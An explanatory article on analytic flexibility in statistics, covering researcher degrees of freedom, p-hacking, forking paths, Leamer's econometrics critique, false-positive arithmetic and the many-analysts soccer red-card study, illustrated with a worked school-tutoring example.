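# Analytic flexibility, forking paths and many-analysts studies

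## What analytic flexibility is

Analytic flexibility is the freedom researchers have to choose among several reasonable ways of analysing the same data. In nearly every empirical study, someone has to decide which records to leave out, how to turn raw measurements into an outcome, what to adjust for and which test to run, and textbooks seldom settle these matters. Competent researchers can therefore reach different answers to the same question from the same data, as happened when teams tested one soccer dataset for racial bias in red cards. Readers of a finished paper normally see only one analysis and cannot tell what results the others would have given. Economists have worried about this since at least the 1980s, and psychologists mostly since 2011. Language-model agents that write and run analysis code now make the same choices.

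In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) gave this freedom its other common name, researcher degrees of freedom. The phrase plays on "degrees of freedom", the statistical term for the number of values in a calculation that are free to vary. The decisions they list include whether to collect more data, which observations to exclude, which variables to control for and which measures to combine. To see how much guidance a field offers on one small decision, they checked the rules for discarding reaction times in roughly 30 *Psychological Science* articles. They found six different cut-offs for "too fast" and twelve for "too slow", which makes 72 possible pairs. They wrote that none of these rules is "necessarily incorrect", so a researcher can justify any of them.

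### One dataset, 288 analyses

In an invented example, a school offers free evening tutoring in mathematics. Of its 200 final-year pupils, 100 sign up, and all 200 sit an exam at the end of the year. Did the tutoring help?

The analyst first has to decide which pupils to include and in which group. Ten of the pupils who signed up for tutoring came to fewer than three sessions. The analyst could keep them in the tutored group, exclude them, or move them to the untutored group because they had hardly any tutoring. A few pupils from both groups were ill on the day of the test and sat a later paper, and the analyst could include or exclude them. The analyst then has to choose the outcome, which could be whether a pupil passed, the mark itself, or the gain over last year's mark.

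Pupils chose whether to come, so the two groups may have differed from the start. To compare like with like, an analyst can adjust for background variables, called covariates. The analyst might use none, last year's mark, that mark and household income, or both of these and the class teacher. The analyst must also choose a model, and each outcome allows at least two. For passing and failing, the analyst can use logistic regression, which works with odds, or a linear model, which works with percentages. For marks, the options include ordinary regression, which compares averages, and median regression, which is less affected by a few extreme marks. The final choice is how to calculate the standard error, a measure of how much the result would typically vary from one sample of pupils to another. The usual formula treats the 200 pupils as independent, but classmates share a teacher and a timetable,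 so their results may be similar. A clustered standard error allows for this similarity and is often larger.

Each of these points is a fork, a place where several options are defensible. An analysis path is the full set of choices that leads from the dataset to a reported result, from the exclusions to the final test. A specification is narrower: one fitted model with its variables, sample and method fixed. The number of paths is the product of the options at each fork:

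3 (poor attenders) × 2 (late sitters) × 3 (outcomes) × 4 (covariate sets) × 2 (models) × 2 (standard errors) = 288

One more fork with two options would double the number of paths to 576. There can be fewer different answers than paths, because some paths give the same result. For example, if an analyst adjusts for last year's mark, using the gain over that mark as the outcome gives exactly the same tutoring effect as using the raw mark.

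### Reading one result

Suppose the analyst keeps every pupil, counts the ten with poor attendance as tutored, uses passing as the outcome, adjusts for no covariates, fits a logistic regression and treats pupils as independent. Then 70 of the tutored pupils passed, compared with 58 of the others.

An estimate is the number that an analysis produces for an unknown quantity. The gap of 12 percentage points is one estimate of tutoring's effect. It is also an effect size, which measures how large a difference is, not how certain it is. Logistic regression reports this effect in the form of an odds ratio. The odds of passing are 70 to 30 (2.33) with tutoring and 58 to 42 (1.38) without, so the odds ratio is 2.33 divided by 1.38, or 1.69. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Tutored pupils were 1.21 times as likely to pass (70 per cent divided by 58 per cent), not 1.69 times, because an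 odds ratio compares odds rather than probabilities.

The 95 per cent confidence interval around this odds ratio runs from 0.94 to 3.03. If the school repeated the study many times, and the model's assumptions held, 95 per cent of intervals built this way would contain the true value. This interval includes 1, so the data are compatible with both no effect and a large one.

The p-value is 0.08. Gelman (2014), in *I didn't say that! Part 2*, defines a p-value as the probability of seeing something at least as extreme as the data if the null hypothesis were true. The null hypothesis here is that tutoring makes no difference. If that were true, about 8 samples out of 100 would show a gap at least this wide, in either direction. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, spelled this out because *American Scientist* had just printed an article by him and Eric Loken whose second sentence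 wrongly defined the p-value as the probability that a result is really random variation. The magazine's editors had added the sentence, and Gelman and Loken had missed it when they checked the text. In the school's case, the mistake would turn 0.08 into "an 8 per cent chance that the tutoring did nothing", which the calculation does not support. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found such misreadings widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

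By convention, a result is statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05, so this one is not significant. Suppose the analyst changes only how the analysis handles the ten pupils who hardly came, five of whom passed.

| The ten poor attenders | Tutored who passed | Others who passed | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as tutored | 70 of 100 | 58 of 100 | 1.69 | 0.94 to 3.03 | 0.08 |
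| Leave out | 65 of 90 | 58 of 100 | 1.88 | 1.02 to 3.46 | 0.04 |
| Count as untutored | 65 of 90 | 63 of 110 | 1.94 | 1.07 to 3.52 | 0.03 |

The three estimates barely differ, and their intervals overlap almost entirely. But researchers would report only two of these rows as evidence that tutoring works.

The rows also differ in their estimand, the exact quantity that an analysis aims to estimate. The first row concerns the effect of signing up, which matters to a school deciding whether to offer tutoring. The other two come closer to the effect of attending, which matters more to a parent. Two analyses may therefore disagree because "did the tutoring help?" was too vague and the analysts answered different questions.

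None of the three p-values in the table accounts for the other two. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) explains that a p-value is conditional on the path, so it describes how results would vary over repeated samples if the analyst always ran the same analysis.

### Error, fraud, p-hacking and forking paths

A reported result can mislead in several ways, which readers tend to confuse. The simplest is error. For example, the school's analyst might enter absent pupils as having scored zero. No reviewer would defend that once it was found, and the remedy is to correct it. Errors are common. In *Psychology’s Renaissance*, Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn (2018) cite a check of 4,077 test results in psychology journals, in which 54 per cent of the articles had at least one internal inconsistency and 12 per cent had one that changed whether a result was significant.

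Fraud means inventing or falsifying data, as when an analyst makes up 30 pupils. The social psychologist Diederik Stapel confessed to decades of it. Nelson and colleagues quote another finding from the committees that investigated him. One of his experiments used a six-item questionnaire, but its dataset held only four of the items, and in another experiment two different items were missing. Neither omission was mentioned. An analyst can leave items out according to how the results look without inventing any data.

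That practice is p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one gives the wanted result, usually a p-value below 0.05, and reporting that one. The school's analyst p-hacks by running 40 of the 288 paths and writing up the third row of the table. Every number in the write-up is correct, but the chance of a false alarm is well above the stated 5 per cent. Simmons and colleagues, who later coined the word, attributed the behaviour to ambiguity about the right choice and the wish for a significant finding, rather than to malice. Together, these let people convince themselves that whichever option works is the right one. P-hacking also seems to have been common. In a survey of psychologists that Nelson and colleagues cite, about 65 per cent admitted dropping an outcome measure when they reported a study.

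Forking paths are harder to see because the analyst may run only one test. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013), named after a Borges story, uses notation to explain the difference. Let *y* be the data, φ the set of analytic choices and *T* the resulting test statistic.

- With a plan fixed in advance, the analyst computes *T*(*y*; φ), and φ would have been the same whatever the data looked like.
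- With forking paths, the analyst computes *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)): one test, but the choices depend on the data.
- With p-hacking, or "fishing", the analyst computes *T*(*y*; φ₁), *T*(*y*; φ₂) and so on, and reports the best.

In the school example, the analyst notices in the data that ten pupils barely came and that half of them failed. It seems obvious that someone who came once was not really tutored, so the analyst excludes all ten. The single test gives p = 0.04, and the analyst can truthfully say that no other test was run. But if all ten had passed, they might have looked like quick learners who needed only a session or two, and keeping them would have seemed just as obvious. The p-value is calculated on the assumption that the analyst would have used the same exclusion rule in every sample, which is false here.

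A p-value depends on data that did not occur, so Gelman and Loken argue that anyone who relies on one has to accept questions about how they would have analysed those other datasets. They grant that it is odd to criticise researchers for what they would have done with data they never had. Their argument is weakened by the fact that nobody can observe those analyses, so the evidence has to be indirect. Their best evidence is a pair of papers published in the same journal in the same year. One reported that women at peak fertility are more likely to wear red or pink, and compared days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days. The other, on fertility and voting, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. The clothing researchers replied that their window was standard practice in the field. It may have been, but the second paper shows that the standard allowed more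 than one choice, and neither team had registered its plan beforehand.

A researcher can also defend letting the data guide the analysis, on the grounds that a paper should report what turned up. Gelman and Loken have some sympathy with this, and say that much of their own best work began with looking at data. But the p-value then loses its usual meaning. This is true even if the analyst made the choices early, while still cleaning the file. Gelman (2018), in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices in analysis*, counts those choices as forks too.

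Gelman and Loken came to regret the terms "fishing" and "p-hacking" because researchers who know they ran only one test hear an accusation, reject it, and conclude that they have no problem. An honest account of every test run will expose p-hacking but can fail to reveal forking paths, because the researcher may have run only one test.

### The earlier warning in economics

Leamer (1983) had described much of this to economists a generation earlier. In *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, he wrote that his colleagues fitted many statistical models, "perhaps thousands", and published the one or several they found pleasing. He included himself, and asked whether his choices depended on "what I had for breakfast". He sometimes took error terms to be correlated and sometimes did not, and he kept the observations from the 1950s in some analyses and dropped them in others.

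His mathematical argument was that when a study is not a perfect experiment, the uncertainty of an estimate has two parts, *S* and *M*. *S* is sampling uncertainty, which shrinks as the sample grows. *M* comes from possible bias, such as from variables left out or badly measured. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't reduce *M*, and the data can't reveal how large it is. He compared this to measuring the width of a coin by handing out rulers to a room full of volunteers. Three more rooms of volunteers would halve the standard error, but after that, improving the estimate would require replacing the rulers with a micrometer.

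Leamer then applied the idea to whether executions deter murder, using 1950 data from 44 American states. A regression with all his variables estimated that each execution prevented 13 murders, with a standard error of 7. He imagined five researchers who disagreed about which variables had to be in the model and which were optional, and worked out the most extreme estimates each could reach by manipulating the optional ones. One who saw murder as a response to incentives could get only between 10 and 16 murders prevented per execution. One who attributed murder to poverty could get anything from almost 26 prevented to 12 extra murders caused. Leamer judged any inference from these data too fragile to believe. His ranges are a poor guide to what a typical analyst would report, because the method allows weighted mixtures of variables that nobody would choose in practice. He proposed that researchers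 publish how their conclusions change with their assumptions.

The essay became famous, though its effect on practice is disputed. Leamer (1985), in *Self-Interpretation*, recalled that his ideas had been widely ignored until he stated them contentiously. The economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, in *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics*, accept that checking results against alternative specifications did some good, but credit more of the improvement to better research designs, such as real and natural experiments. A better design removes some forks. If the school had assigned the tutoring places by lottery, the choice of covariates would matter much less, but the analyst would still have to decide how to treat the ten pupils who hardly came.

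### What "defensible" means

All of this depends on the options being reasonable. An analysis is defensible if competent reviewers find no major methodological error in it, a standard close to the one in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*. One defensible analysis can still be better than another.

Adjusting for homework marks from the spring term would clearly be a mistake, because tutoring may have raised those marks, and the adjustment would then remove part of the effect the school wants to know about. Leaving out the ten poor attenders is harder to judge. One reviewer will say that a pupil who came once was not tutored. Another will object that struggling pupils are the most likely to give up, so dropping them only from the tutored group makes the programme look better than it is. A third may accept the exclusion if the report presents the result as the effect of attending. All three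 reviewers understand the statistics, but they disagree about why pupils stop coming, which the exam file doesn't record.

So people judge which analyses are defensible, and their judgment depends on the habits of their field and their own tastes. In *Forking paths in LLMs for data analysis*, a colleague recalls Gelman remarking at a workshop that all analysts like to think their own mix of flexibility and rigour is the right one. A strict panel of reviewers might reject both significant rows in the school's table, while a lenient one would accept all three rows.

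## How unreported choices produce false positives

Suppose the evening tutoring made no difference to anyone's results. An analyst who fixes one analysis in advance and tests at the 5 per cent level still has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, which is a significant result where no effect exists. An analyst who runs several tests and would take any significant one as evidence that tutoring works has a higher chance. The increase depends on the number of tests and how similar they are.

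### The arithmetic of several tests

When no effect exists, each test has a 0.95 chance of coming out non-significant. If the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about the others, the chance that all K of them come out non-significant is 0.95 multiplied by itself K times. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

1 − 0.95^K

or 1 − (1 − α)^K for a threshold α other than 0.05. Ten tests give 40 per cent and twenty give 64 per cent. From the fourteenth test onwards, a false positive is more likely than not.

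Tests on the same dataset are rarely independent. If the tutored pupils have a lucky exam day, they will look better on marks, passes and gains over last year. Testing the passes after the marks therefore adds less to the chance of a false positive than an independent test would. At a correlation of 1, all the tests give the same result and the false-positive rate stays at 5 per cent. The last column below shows the rate when every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.8, calculated by numerical integration for normal test statistics.

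| Number of tests | Chance of a false positive, independent tests | Chance of a false positive, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 10% |
| 10 | 40% | 17% |
| 20 | 64% | 22% |
| 100 | 99% | 36% |

So correlation lowers the figure a good deal, but a hundred closely related tests still give about seven times the advertised rate.

The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With three tests, each p-value would have to fall below 0.017 instead of 0.05. This is too strict for correlated tests. *Bound on FWER for correlated normal distribution* (Das and Bhandari, 2019) shows that for a large number of equally correlated normal tests, the chance of any false positive after the correction is at most α(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.8, that is at most 1 per cent instead of the intended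 5, and the stricter threshold makes the analyst miss more real effects. Simmons and colleagues rejected such corrections on practical grounds, because nobody can say how many choices contributed to a given finding, and without an agreed rule for counting them, analysts could adjust the correction too.

### Four choices that give 61 per cent

To measure how often ordinary research habits produce false positives, Simmons and colleagues simulated experiments with no real effect. They drew random observations from a normal distribution, 20 for each of two conditions, and had a hypothetical researcher make one or more of four choices. They simulated 15,000 samples for each scenario and counted a sample as a false positive if at least one of the available analyses was significant.

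| What the researcher may do | Rate at p < 0.05 | Rate at p < 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Test two outcomes (correlated at 0.5) and their average | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Test at 20 per condition, then add 10 more and test again | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Adjust for gender, or look for an effect that differs by gender | 11.7% | 2.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any pair, or the trend across all three | 12.6% | 2.8% |
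| First two combined | 14.4% | 3.3% |
| First three combined | 30.9% | 8.4% |
| All four combined | 60.7% | 21.5% |

The first row involves three tests, which would give a false-positive rate of 14.3 per cent if they were independent. The final figure is about what 18 independent tests would give. It is also much higher than the figure of about 36 per cent that the four choices would produce if each added only its own separate chance of a false positive. The options multiply, as in the school example, because each outcome can be tested with each pair of conditions, with or without gender.

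The second choice, adding participants when a result falls short of significance, looks the most innocent, and many colleagues of Simmons and his co-authors thought it trivial. In a further simulation, a researcher started with 10 observations per condition, tested again after each new one and gave up at 50. This produced a significant effect 22 per cent of the time. Starting with 20 per condition and testing after every 20 more still produced one 10.4 per cent of the time.

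The 61 per cent rate applies to a researcher who uses all four kinds of flexibility and studies an effect that doesn't exist. The share of published findings that are false also depends on how many researchers do this and how often their hypotheses are true, which the simulation doesn't cover. Replication Index's *False False Positive Psychology* (2021) objects that combining all four practices in every study is massive p-hacking and amounts to fraud, even if professional bodies tolerate it. On that view, the figure gives no reason to think that a little flexibility has filled the journals with false results. Simmons and colleagues thought their estimates might be too low, because they left out other common choices, such as excluding participants. For a researcher who occasionally uses one of the four practices, the single-choice rates of 8 to 13 per cent are a better guide.

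### The song that made people younger

Simmons and colleagues also ran two real experiments with students at the University of Pennsylvania. In the first, 30 students listened to either "Hot Potato", a children's song by The Wiggles, or "Kalimba", an instrumental that came free with Windows 7. Those who heard the children's song said they felt older (p = 0.033), which is unlikely but possible. The second experiment was meant to produce a result that had to be false. Twenty students heard either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by The Beatles or "Kalimba" and then gave their dates of birth. After adjusting for the ages of the students' fathers, the researchers found that the Beatles group was younger, at 20.1 years against 21.5 (p = 0.040).

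A song cannot change a person's date of birth, so the difference came from chance, helped by selection. The researchers then reported the second study again with the missing details restored. They had tested 34 students and dropped a condition in which some of them listened to "Hot Potato". They had checked the results after roughly every ten participants, with no rule for when to stop. They had also asked how old the students felt, how much they would enjoy eating at a diner, their political orientation, their mothers' ages, the square root of 100 and several other things. Any of these could have served as an outcome or a covariate.

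The result depended on the choice of covariate. Without adjustment for the fathers' ages, the gap shrank to 20.3 against 21.2 years and was far from significant (p = 0.33). The short version reported only the adjusted result. It also left out the first study's outcome, which now went in the wrong direction, with students who heard the Beatles song feeling somewhat older, although that difference was not significant either. Yet the short version described real participants and legitimate tests, and it followed the reporting standards of the time.

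### Which choices matter most

Simmons and colleagues chose their four examples from a longer list of possibilities. Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023), in *Big little lies*, gathered twelve p-hacking strategies from the literature and simulated them with two simple methods, the t-test (which compares two averages) and regression with one predictor. The true effect was always zero. Sample sizes ran from 30 to 300, and the effort was what they thought a researcher might plausibly make by hand. Some of the results were:

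| Strategy | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Choose among 10 uncorrelated outcomes | about 40% |
| Try 12 methods of finding and removing outliers | almost 30% |
| Take the logarithm, reciprocal or square root of a variable | over 25% |
| Test everyone, then each half of a two-way split such as sex | just over 10% |
| Cut a continuous predictor into groups in different ways | about 10% |
| Switch between the t-test and its standard alternatives | about 7.5% |
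| Round a p-value of 0.051 down to 0.05 | 5.1% |

Stefan and Schönbrodt trace the differences to the number of tests and how much the data change from one test to the next. Switching to another version of the t-test keeps the same observations, so the p-value usually changes little, whereas switching to a new outcome replaces half the information in the analysis. Adding covariates makes little difference unless they are correlated with the outcome, and the method of filling in missing values matters far more when 20 per cent of the values are missing than when 5 per cent are. By this reasoning, the school's analyst is more likely to get a significant result by switching between marks and passes than by reclassifying ten poor attenders. Reclassifying them produced a significant result in the earlier example only because the p-value was already 0.08.

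Trying one strategy after another raises the false-positive rate further, but later strategies add less. When researchers tried three methods of removing outliers alone, the rate was 15 per cent. The same three methods added only 3.5 percentage points when they came last, after filling in missing values, transforming variables and dropping questionnaire items. In Simmons and colleagues' study, by contrast, the last choice doubled the rate, probably because they let the choices combine, whereas Stefan and Schönbrodt mostly applied them in sequence.

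Larger samples barely reduced the false-positive rate. In most of the simulations, a determined p-hacker got false positives about as often with 300 participants per group as with 30. Lowering the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 helped more, though the reduction was smaller than the tenfold drop expected without p-hacking.

The authors acknowledge that all these rates rest on their guesses about effort. In surveys, researchers have reported whether they ever drop an outcome or exclude data after seeing the effect on the results, and 38 per cent in one survey admitted to excluding data this way. No survey has covered how many alternatives researchers try before stopping.

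### Why the selected estimate is too large

Selection also distorts the size of the reported effect. Take K estimates of an effect that is really zero, each with standard error *s*, and let every pair have correlation *r*. If the estimates are normal, each one can be split into a part that all of them share and a part of its own:

estimate *i* = *s* × (√*r* × *Z*₀ + √(1 − *r*) × *Z*ᵢ)

Here *Z*₀ and all the *Z*ᵢ are independent standard normal values, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *Z*₀ is the luck of the whole sample, such as the tutored pupils' good day. It is the same in every estimate, so picking among them cannot exploit it, and its average is zero. Picking the largest estimate means picking the largest *Z*ᵢ. If *m* is the expected maximum of K standard normal values, the selected estimate is too high on average by

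*s* × √(1 − *r*) × *m*

*m* grows slowly with the number of estimates, from about 0.56 for two to 1.5 for ten and 2.5 for a hundred. With a hundred estimates and a correlation of 0.8, the inflation is √0.2 × 2.5, or about 1.1 standard errors. In the school's data, the standard error of the gap in pass rates was 6.7 percentage points. If the analyst reported the largest of a hundred such estimates, tutoring that did nothing would appear, on average, to raise the pass rate by about 7.5 points. If tutoring did help, its benefit would be overestimated by the same amount.

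Quadrupling the number of pupils would halve both *s* and the inflation in percentage points. But the inflation would still be 1.1 standard errors, and significance depends on how many standard errors the estimate is from zero. This explains why Stefan and Schönbrodt found that larger samples moved p-hacked effect sizes closer to zero but did little to reduce false positives. The formula covers only random error, not the bias that Leamer warned more data would not reduce.

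Reporting only significant results inflates estimates in a second way. With a standard error of 6.7 points, a gap has to exceed about 13 points to be significant. If tutoring really raised the pass rate by 5 points, any significant estimate in its favour would be at least 2.6 times the true benefit.

Unreported choices do not necessarily make whole fields wrong about their main effects. Head, Holman and colleagues (2015), in *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science*, text-mined p-values from papers across the sciences and concluded that p-hacking was widespread. They also judged its effect weak compared with the real effects under study, and thought it had probably not drastically altered the conclusions of meta-analyses, which pool many studies. This is less reassuring for someone relying on a single small study.

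### One test, chosen after seeing the data

So far, the researcher has been willing to run more than one test. Stefan and Schönbrodt point out that the false-positive rate depends on how many tests a researcher would have been willing to run, even if the first one succeeds and the researcher stops there. Gelman and Loken's forking paths extend the problem to researchers who never intended to run a second test.

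They imagine a researcher who gives Democrats and Republicans a short mathematics test, with the problems set either in health care or in the military. The hypothesis is that context matters, so that Democrats do better on the health care version and Republicans on the military one. The pattern might appear only among men, and the researcher could explain that men are more ideological. It might appear only among women, who could be more sensitive to context. Gelman and Loken list several more possibilities, but two are enough to work through the argument:

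1. The 5 per cent error rate describes a procedure. It is how often that procedure would give a significant result over many samples if context made no difference.
2. The procedure includes the way the researcher picks the test. Here, the researcher looks at the data, sees a stronger pattern among men (relative to its standard error) and tests the men only.
3. In a sample with a stronger pattern among women, the same researcher would have tested the women only, and would have had an equally good explanation.
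4. The researcher therefore gets a false positive whenever the stronger of the two patterns is significant, which is the same as saying whenever at least one of them is. Men and women are separate groups of people, so the two tests are independent and the rate is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 per cent.

Michael Wiebe, a doctoral student in economics, asked Gelman in 2018 whether forking paths were simply multiple testing. If one researcher looks at the data and tests only the group that seems to show the stronger effect, and a p-hacker tests both groups and reports the better result, they would publish the same finding from any given sample. Their error rates are therefore identical, and the only difference is that the p-hacker ran the second test.

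An analyst can look at some features of the data without raising the false-positive rate. If the school's analyst chose a rule for outliers without knowing which pupils had been tutored, the choice could not favour either group, and the rate would stay at 5 per cent. The rate can rise when the choice depends on the comparison that the analyst is about to test.

Nobody can observe what an analyst would have done with other data, so critics could imagine alternative analyses for any study and hold them against the researchers. Jessica Tracy and Alec Beall, who ran the study of red and pink clothing, objected that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis from earlier work. Gelman and Loken accept this, but reply that one scientific hypothesis can correspond to many statistical ones. An effect for either colour alone would have fitted the theory. After Tracy and Beall published a further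 defence with details of their analysis, Gelman (2014) repeated that even a single analysis can have a multiple comparisons problem.

Gelman and Loken find the same looseness in an experiment on extrasensory perception by the psychologist Daryl Bem. His students guessed the future position of erotic pictures correctly 53.1 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance (p = 0.01), but did no better than chance with other pictures. Bem said that he had predicted the result for erotic pictures from earlier research, and had left open whether students could also anticipate the others. Gelman and Loken observe that if the students had done worse than chance on the erotic pictures, he could have said that arousal interfered with their powers. They ask researchers who insist that they would have analysed any dataset in the same way why they don't register their plan beforehand.

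This reply shifts the burden of proof, but it doesn't establish the true error rate. Someone who would have done the same analysis on any data has an error rate of 5 per cent, whether or not anyone believes it. New data offer a better check. Gelman and Loken describe a case in which the psychologists Brian Nosek, Jeffrey Spies and Matt Motyl found a large, significant link between political attitudes and perceptual judgment. Before publishing, they repeated the study with a fixed analysis and a sample big enough to detect an effect of that size more than 99 per cent of the time, and got a p-value of 0.59.

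Rubin (2023), in *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated*, disputes the first step of the argument. He calculates the rate of Type I errors, or false positives, for the claim a researcher reports, not for everything the researcher did or might have done. K in the formula is therefore the number of tests behind that claim. If a researcher tests whether men and women differ in their liking for ice cream in many European countries and reports only France, the result is biased evidence about Europe. But the claim about France rests on one test, so Rubin puts its error rate at 5 per cent. If a researcher instead claims that women are more left-wing because they differ from men on one of three political attitudes, K is 3 and the rate is 14.3 per cent. Readers can see those three tests and correct for them, so in Rubin's view they do not need to know about unreported ones. He accepts that selective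 analysis can mislead, but classes the resulting mistakes as errors of theory, which have no calculable rate.

This accounting is reasonable for a study that tests twenty hypotheses and reports each as a separate claim. Rubin cites a review of 109 articles in which every case of multiple testing was of that kind. The accounting works less well for the tutoring data, where all 288 paths address one question and the school would have taken a significant result from any of them as evidence that tutoring works. The narrow claim that tutored pupils passed more often once the analyst excluded ten of them may have an error rate of 5 per cent in Rubin's sense. But to decide whether to pay for another year of tutoring, the school needs to know how often an analyst with this much freedom would recommend a programme that does nothing.

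## The soccer red-card study

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same dataset and asked them whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The project popularised the many-analysts study, in which independent teams answer the same question with the same data.

A red card sends a player off for the rest of the match and leaves his team one player short. Referees give it for offences such as violent tackles. They often have to judge whether a player meant to foul an opponent or was going for the ball, and prejudice could affect that judgment.

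### The data and the teams

A sports statistics company supplied records of 2,053 men who played in the top divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain in the 2012–13 season. The records covered the players' encounters with 3,147 referees over their careers up to June 2014. Each of the 146,028 rows described one player-referee pair, with the number of matches they had shared and the cards the player had received. Two raters who did not know the research question scored skin tone from photographs, which were available for 1,586 players. The organisers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, so an odds ratio in this study compares players with very dark skin to players with very light skin.

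The dataset gave each player's age, club and league at the time the company compiled it, not at the time of the red card, and this weakness became important later.

The organisers recruited analysts through Twitter, academic blogs and word of mouth. Of the 77 researchers who expressed interest, 61 stayed to the end, working in 29 teams. These researchers came from psychology, statistics, economics, sociology and other fields. Thirty-eight had doctorates, and 24 had published at least one article on methods or statistics.

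Each team first analysed the data alone and sent the organisers a description of its approach. The organisers removed the results and passed the descriptions to the other teams for comment, and each team received feedback from about five others. The teams could then change their analyses before submitting a final report. Silberzahn and colleagues expected this feedback, if anything, to bring the analyses closer together. The teams saw one another's results and debated them by email only after the final reports were in.

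During that debate, the leader of Team 10 noticed that some teams might have missed a significant effect because they had adjusted for club and league. The organisers asked the ten teams that had used one or both variables to rerun their models without them, but let each team choose which version to report. One co-author, the psychologist Daniel Molden, strongly disagreed with giving them the choice. He pointed out that 150 to 200 players per league change clubs or leagues each year, so a player's latest club says little about where he was when he received a card years earlier. He considered adjusting for it a major mistake rather than a defensible choice.

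### What the teams found

The odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a significant positive effect, nine found no significant effect, and none found a significant negative effect.

A median odds ratio of 1.31 means that the odds of a red card were 31 per cent higher for players with very dark skin. But red cards are rare. *A formal framework for generalized reporting methods in parametric settings* (2022), which fits three types of model to these data, notes that a 30 per cent increase in a tiny probability is itself tiny. If a light-skinned player had a 0.4 per cent chance of a red card in each match, an odds ratio of 1.31 would give a player with very dark skin a chance of about 0.52 per cent, or roughly one more red card in 800 matches.

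The teams differed in three main choices, the first being which covariates to use. Every team accounted for the number of matches played, but they used 21 different combinations of other covariates. Twenty teams adjusted for the player's position, 11 for his height and 11 for his weight, while three adjusted only for the number of matches.

The second fork was how to handle repeated players and referees. The same player or referee appears in many rows, and a referee may be strict or lenient with everyone. Five teams ignored this repetition, eight used clustered standard errors, and fifteen let players, referees or both have their own baseline rates. The remaining team fitted a separate term for each referee.

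Teams also differed in the type of model they used. Fifteen used logistic models (median odds ratio 1.34), six used linear models (1.21), and six used Poisson models, which are designed for counts (1.36). Two used other methods.

| Team | Model | Covariates besides matches played | Repeated players and referees | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Logistic | 0 | Own baseline rates | 1.38 (1.10 to 1.75) |
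| 2 | Logistic | 6 | Clustered standard errors | 1.34 (1.10 to 1.63) |
| 31 | Logistic | 6 | Clustered standard errors | 1.12 (0.88 to 1.43) |
| 4 | Rank correlation | 3 | Ignored | 1.21 (1.20 to 1.21) |
| 12 | Poisson, with extra zeros | 2 | Separate term for each referee | 0.89 (0.49 to 1.60) |
| 27 | Poisson | 1 | Ignored | 2.93 (0.11 to 78.66) |

Teams 2 and 31 look the same at all three forks, but only Team 2 found a significant effect. The difference must come from finer choices, such as which six covariates they used. Team 5 adjusted only for matches played and still got almost the same estimate as Team 2.

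The lowest estimate, 0.89, came from Team 12, and the highest, 2.93, came from Team 27. Neither was significant, and Team 27's interval is so wide that its estimate is almost uninformative. The second-highest estimate, 2.88 from Team 21, is partly a result of the organisers treating the team's regression coefficient of 0.28 as a correlation when they converted it to an odds ratio. The next highest estimate is 1.71. The middle fifteen of the 29 estimates run only from 1.21 to 1.39, so the often-quoted range of 0.89 to 2.93 gives a poor idea of how much a typical pair of teams differed.

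### Expertise, belief and quality

Silberzahn and colleagues looked for features of the teams that might explain the spread. They first split the teams into two groups by qualifications and experience in statistics. In the more expert group, 78 per cent of teams found a significant effect and the median odds ratio was 1.39, compared with 68 per cent and 1.30 in the other group. The estimates varied by about the same amount in both groups.

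The organisers also tested whether teams had found what they expected. Before getting the data, each team leader rated how likely it was that referees gave more red cards to dark-skinned players. The correlation between this rating and the team's final odds ratio was only 0.14. By the final reports, the correlation between belief and result had risen to 0.43. They concluded that analysts had mostly changed their beliefs to fit their results, rather than the reverse. With only 29 teams, though, the confidence interval for the first correlation runs from −0.25 to 0.49, so prior belief may still have had a moderate influence. The teams also had little to gain from a significant result, since the organisers would publish every analysis. The study therefore provides little evidence about researchers who need a particular finding.

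Quality ratings did not predict the results either. Teams whose peers all rated their approach at least 4 out of 7 had a median odds ratio of 1.31, compared with 1.28 for the others. In a later review, two or three analysts familiar with each technique checked the final analyses for seven possible statistical problems. Their ratings had almost no correlation with the odds ratios (0.06).

This correlation would show whether weaker analyses tended to give larger estimates, but it could miss a pattern in which some weaker analyses gave estimates that were too high and others gave estimates that were too low. Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, sorted the teams by how much confidence their peers had in them and found such a pattern. The odds ratios had a standard deviation of only 0.01 among the teams with the top score, compared with 0.51 among those with the lowest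 scores.

The contrast is less dramatic than it looks. The upper limits of the intervals in the lowest group vary so much that the group must include Team 27, which probably accounts for most of the 0.51. The top score was 5, which suggests that the ratings came from the later review, where analysts rated one another on a five-point scale. By then they had seen all the results and may have marked down the unusual ones. Still, the finding suggests that quality may have contributed to the spread.

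### Significant against not significant

The split between the twenty teams that found an effect and the nine that didn't exaggerates their disagreement. Team 11 reported an odds ratio of 1.25, with an interval from 1.05 to 1.49, and Team 1 reported 1.18, with an interval from 0.95 to 1.41. The estimates are close and the intervals mostly overlap, but only Team 11 counts as having found an effect.

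Of the 29 teams' intervals, 23 contain the median estimate of 1.31, including six of the nine from teams that found no significant effect. Those six results are therefore compatible with both no effect and the median estimate.

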